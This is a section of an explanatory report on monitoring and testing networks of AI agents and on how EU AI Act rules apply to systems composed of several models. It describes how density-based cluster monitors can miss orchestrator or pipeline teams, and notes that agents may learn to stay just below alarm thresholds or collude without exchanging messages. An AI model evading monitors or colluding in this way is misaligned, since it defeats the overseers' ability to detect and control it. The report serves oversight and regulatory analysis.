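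### Searching for clusters of agents

The monitoring layer includes a search for early signs of general intelligence in a network. Monitors would draw a graph with agents as points and regular exchanges of messages as links. They would then look for unusually closely connected groups, especially any that also became much better at solving problems or began to accumulate resources.

A simple measure is density, the share of possible links that exist. For a group of k agents,

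density = number of links / [k(k − 1)/2]

One hundred agents have 4,950 possible links between them. If 495 exist, the network's density is 10 percent. If 40 of the 45 possible links among ten of those agents exist, that group's density is 89 percent, so it stands out from the network as a whole.

But a density measure can miss the most capable teams. When an orchestrator directs nine specialists that don't communicate with each other, the team has nine links and a density of 20 percent. A pipeline of ten agents has the same density. Either team might finish difficult jobs without its density looking unusual.

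Tomašev and colleagues would adapt methods from research on human social networks to populations of agents that keep changing. Agents may learn to stay just below the level that triggers an alarm, so the researchers suggest keeping some of the measures secret. They would also look for suspiciously similar behaviour, to catch agents that collude without exchanging messages. A search for clusters relies on the monitor seeing every channel, but OpenAI could not see them all in the July incident. Even one visible link between supposedly isolated agents would have been a warning.

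### Testing more than the parts

A company that tests every model separately still has to decide which combinations to test. The number of groups of k components that it can choose from n is

n! / [k!(n − k)!]

| Size of group, from 20 components | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| 2 | 190 |
| 3 | 1,140 |
| 4 | 4,845 |
| 5 | 15,504 |
| Any size from 2 to 20 | 1,048,555 |

The system's structure can keep the number of combinations to test manageable. If 20 components form a pipeline and each can pass work only to the next, there are 19 neighbouring pairs and 18 neighbouring triples. Permissions can also show which combinations to test first. Suppose four components can read private data, five others take in untrusted web content, and another three can send messages outside the company. Then 60 triples (4 × 5 × 3) have all three parts of the lethal trifecta, about 5 percent of the 1,140 possible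 triples. Testing those first makes sense, but it won't find dangers that nobody has thought to look for or that depend on an unknown channel.

One successful run per group isn't enough, because language models behave differently from run to run. Even after 300 independent runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 percent. Testing each of the 60 triples 300 times takes 18,000 runs. If a supplier then updates one of the 20 models, the change affects 19 pairs and 171 triples, and any old results for those groups may no longer apply. Testers also have to try the system at its real size, as the social dilemmas showed. They should make individual parts fail or turn malicious to see whether the others contain the damage or spread it.

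These safeguards are easier to apply when one organisation owns every component. Reid and colleagues warn that as agents move into shared and open networks, failures become more widespread and harder to detect and repair. A company can test its own agent against imitations of its partners' agents, but the real ones may behave differently or change without notice. The company that assembles the system is best placed to test the whole, because it knows which parts it connected. But it still needs its suppliers to let it attack their components in tests, give it access to their logs and notify it of updates.

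EU law gives the assembler part of this job. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the company providing an agent must obtain technical documentation from whoever supplied its general-purpose model, and take the model's known limitations into account when managing risks. But documentation for two models needn't cover how they behave together. In an open network, such as a market of agents, there may be no assembler. For such markets, Tomašev and colleagues propose independent overseers with the power to investigate and intervene, and shared standards for testing groups of agents by attacking them.

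### Whether the EU's computing threshold reaches a composed system

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems, and a composed system can easily fall outside both. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training material, among other duties. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it for dangers, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to require these extra duties if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

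The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower figure to identify general-purpose models. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. It must also be able to do a wide range of tasks, so a model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech or play chess doesn't count.

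The guidelines' rules for counting operations give very different results depending on how a company combines its models. Suppose it has twelve models, each trained with 10²⁴ operations.

| What the company does | Training operations that count |
|---|---|
| Merges the models' parameters into one model | 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the threshold |
| Trains a new model to imitate them | The new model's own training and the generation of any private training data, but not the twelve models' training |
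| Connects them so that they exchange text | 10²⁴ for each model, below the threshold |

The last row is an inference from what the guidelines leave out. They require providers to add up the training compute when they combine models' parameters, but they have no such rule for separate models that only exchange messages. A trained bridge might count differently because it can join two models' parameters into one network. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. As the rules stand, though, the threshold does not appear to cover a system assembled from smaller models, however capable the system becomes.

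The threshold also does not count the computation a system uses while it runs, so 1,200 cooperating copies of a model have the same training total as one copy. The assembler would not normally become the provider of a new model either. The guidelines suggest that this happens when somebody modifies a model using more than a third of the computation used to train it originally, and connecting frozen models requires no further training.

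The European Commission can still impose the extra duties on a model below the threshold. In its published answers to common questions, it explains that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive for such a designation. This helps if one model in a system is especially risky, but the designation applies only to that model, not to the group.

The gap matters less for many current agents because they run on large general-purpose models whose providers already have their own duties. It could matter more if developers adopted bounded systems. Hyland and colleagues see the lighter rules for specialised models as a useful incentive to build safer systems. But those rules would also reward a company that split a dangerous system into small models that regained its dangerous abilities when they worked together.

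### What regulators said in 2026

The Act's rules for high-risk systems take more account of how systems are combined. They apply to uses such as hiring, policing and access to essential services, and to AI in certain regulated products. In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for comment. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats connected AI systems as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. This includes agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. Under the draft, if one agent sorts job applications, another scores the interviews and a third writes the shortlist, the supplier can't avoid the rules by presenting them as three minor tools.

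This is the clearest official recognition that the whole can need stricter treatment than its parts, but that treatment depends on what the system is for. A network that became able to do almost any intellectual work would not be high-risk for that reason alone. The duties for high-risk agents are also some way off. An amending regulation, which Mayer Brown (2026) describes as applicable from 27 July 2026, made several changes to the Act, and a later version of the European Commission's answers gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the starting dates.

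Enforcement of the model rules began sooner. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports that the EU's AI Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026 and that they cover risks such as AI acting outside human control. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office plans to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail.

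The Commission says agents don't need their own legal category because the definitions of models and systems already cover them, although it calls its views on agents "only preliminary". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) is more doubtful, arguing that the Act assumes systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and well-defined roles for the people responsible, and that agents strain all of these assumptions. An employer that buys three recruitment agents as a package has an obvious supplier to hold responsible, but if the employer's own agent finds and hires the other two for an afternoon, it is much less clear who provided the system, or whether anyone could have assessed it before it was used.
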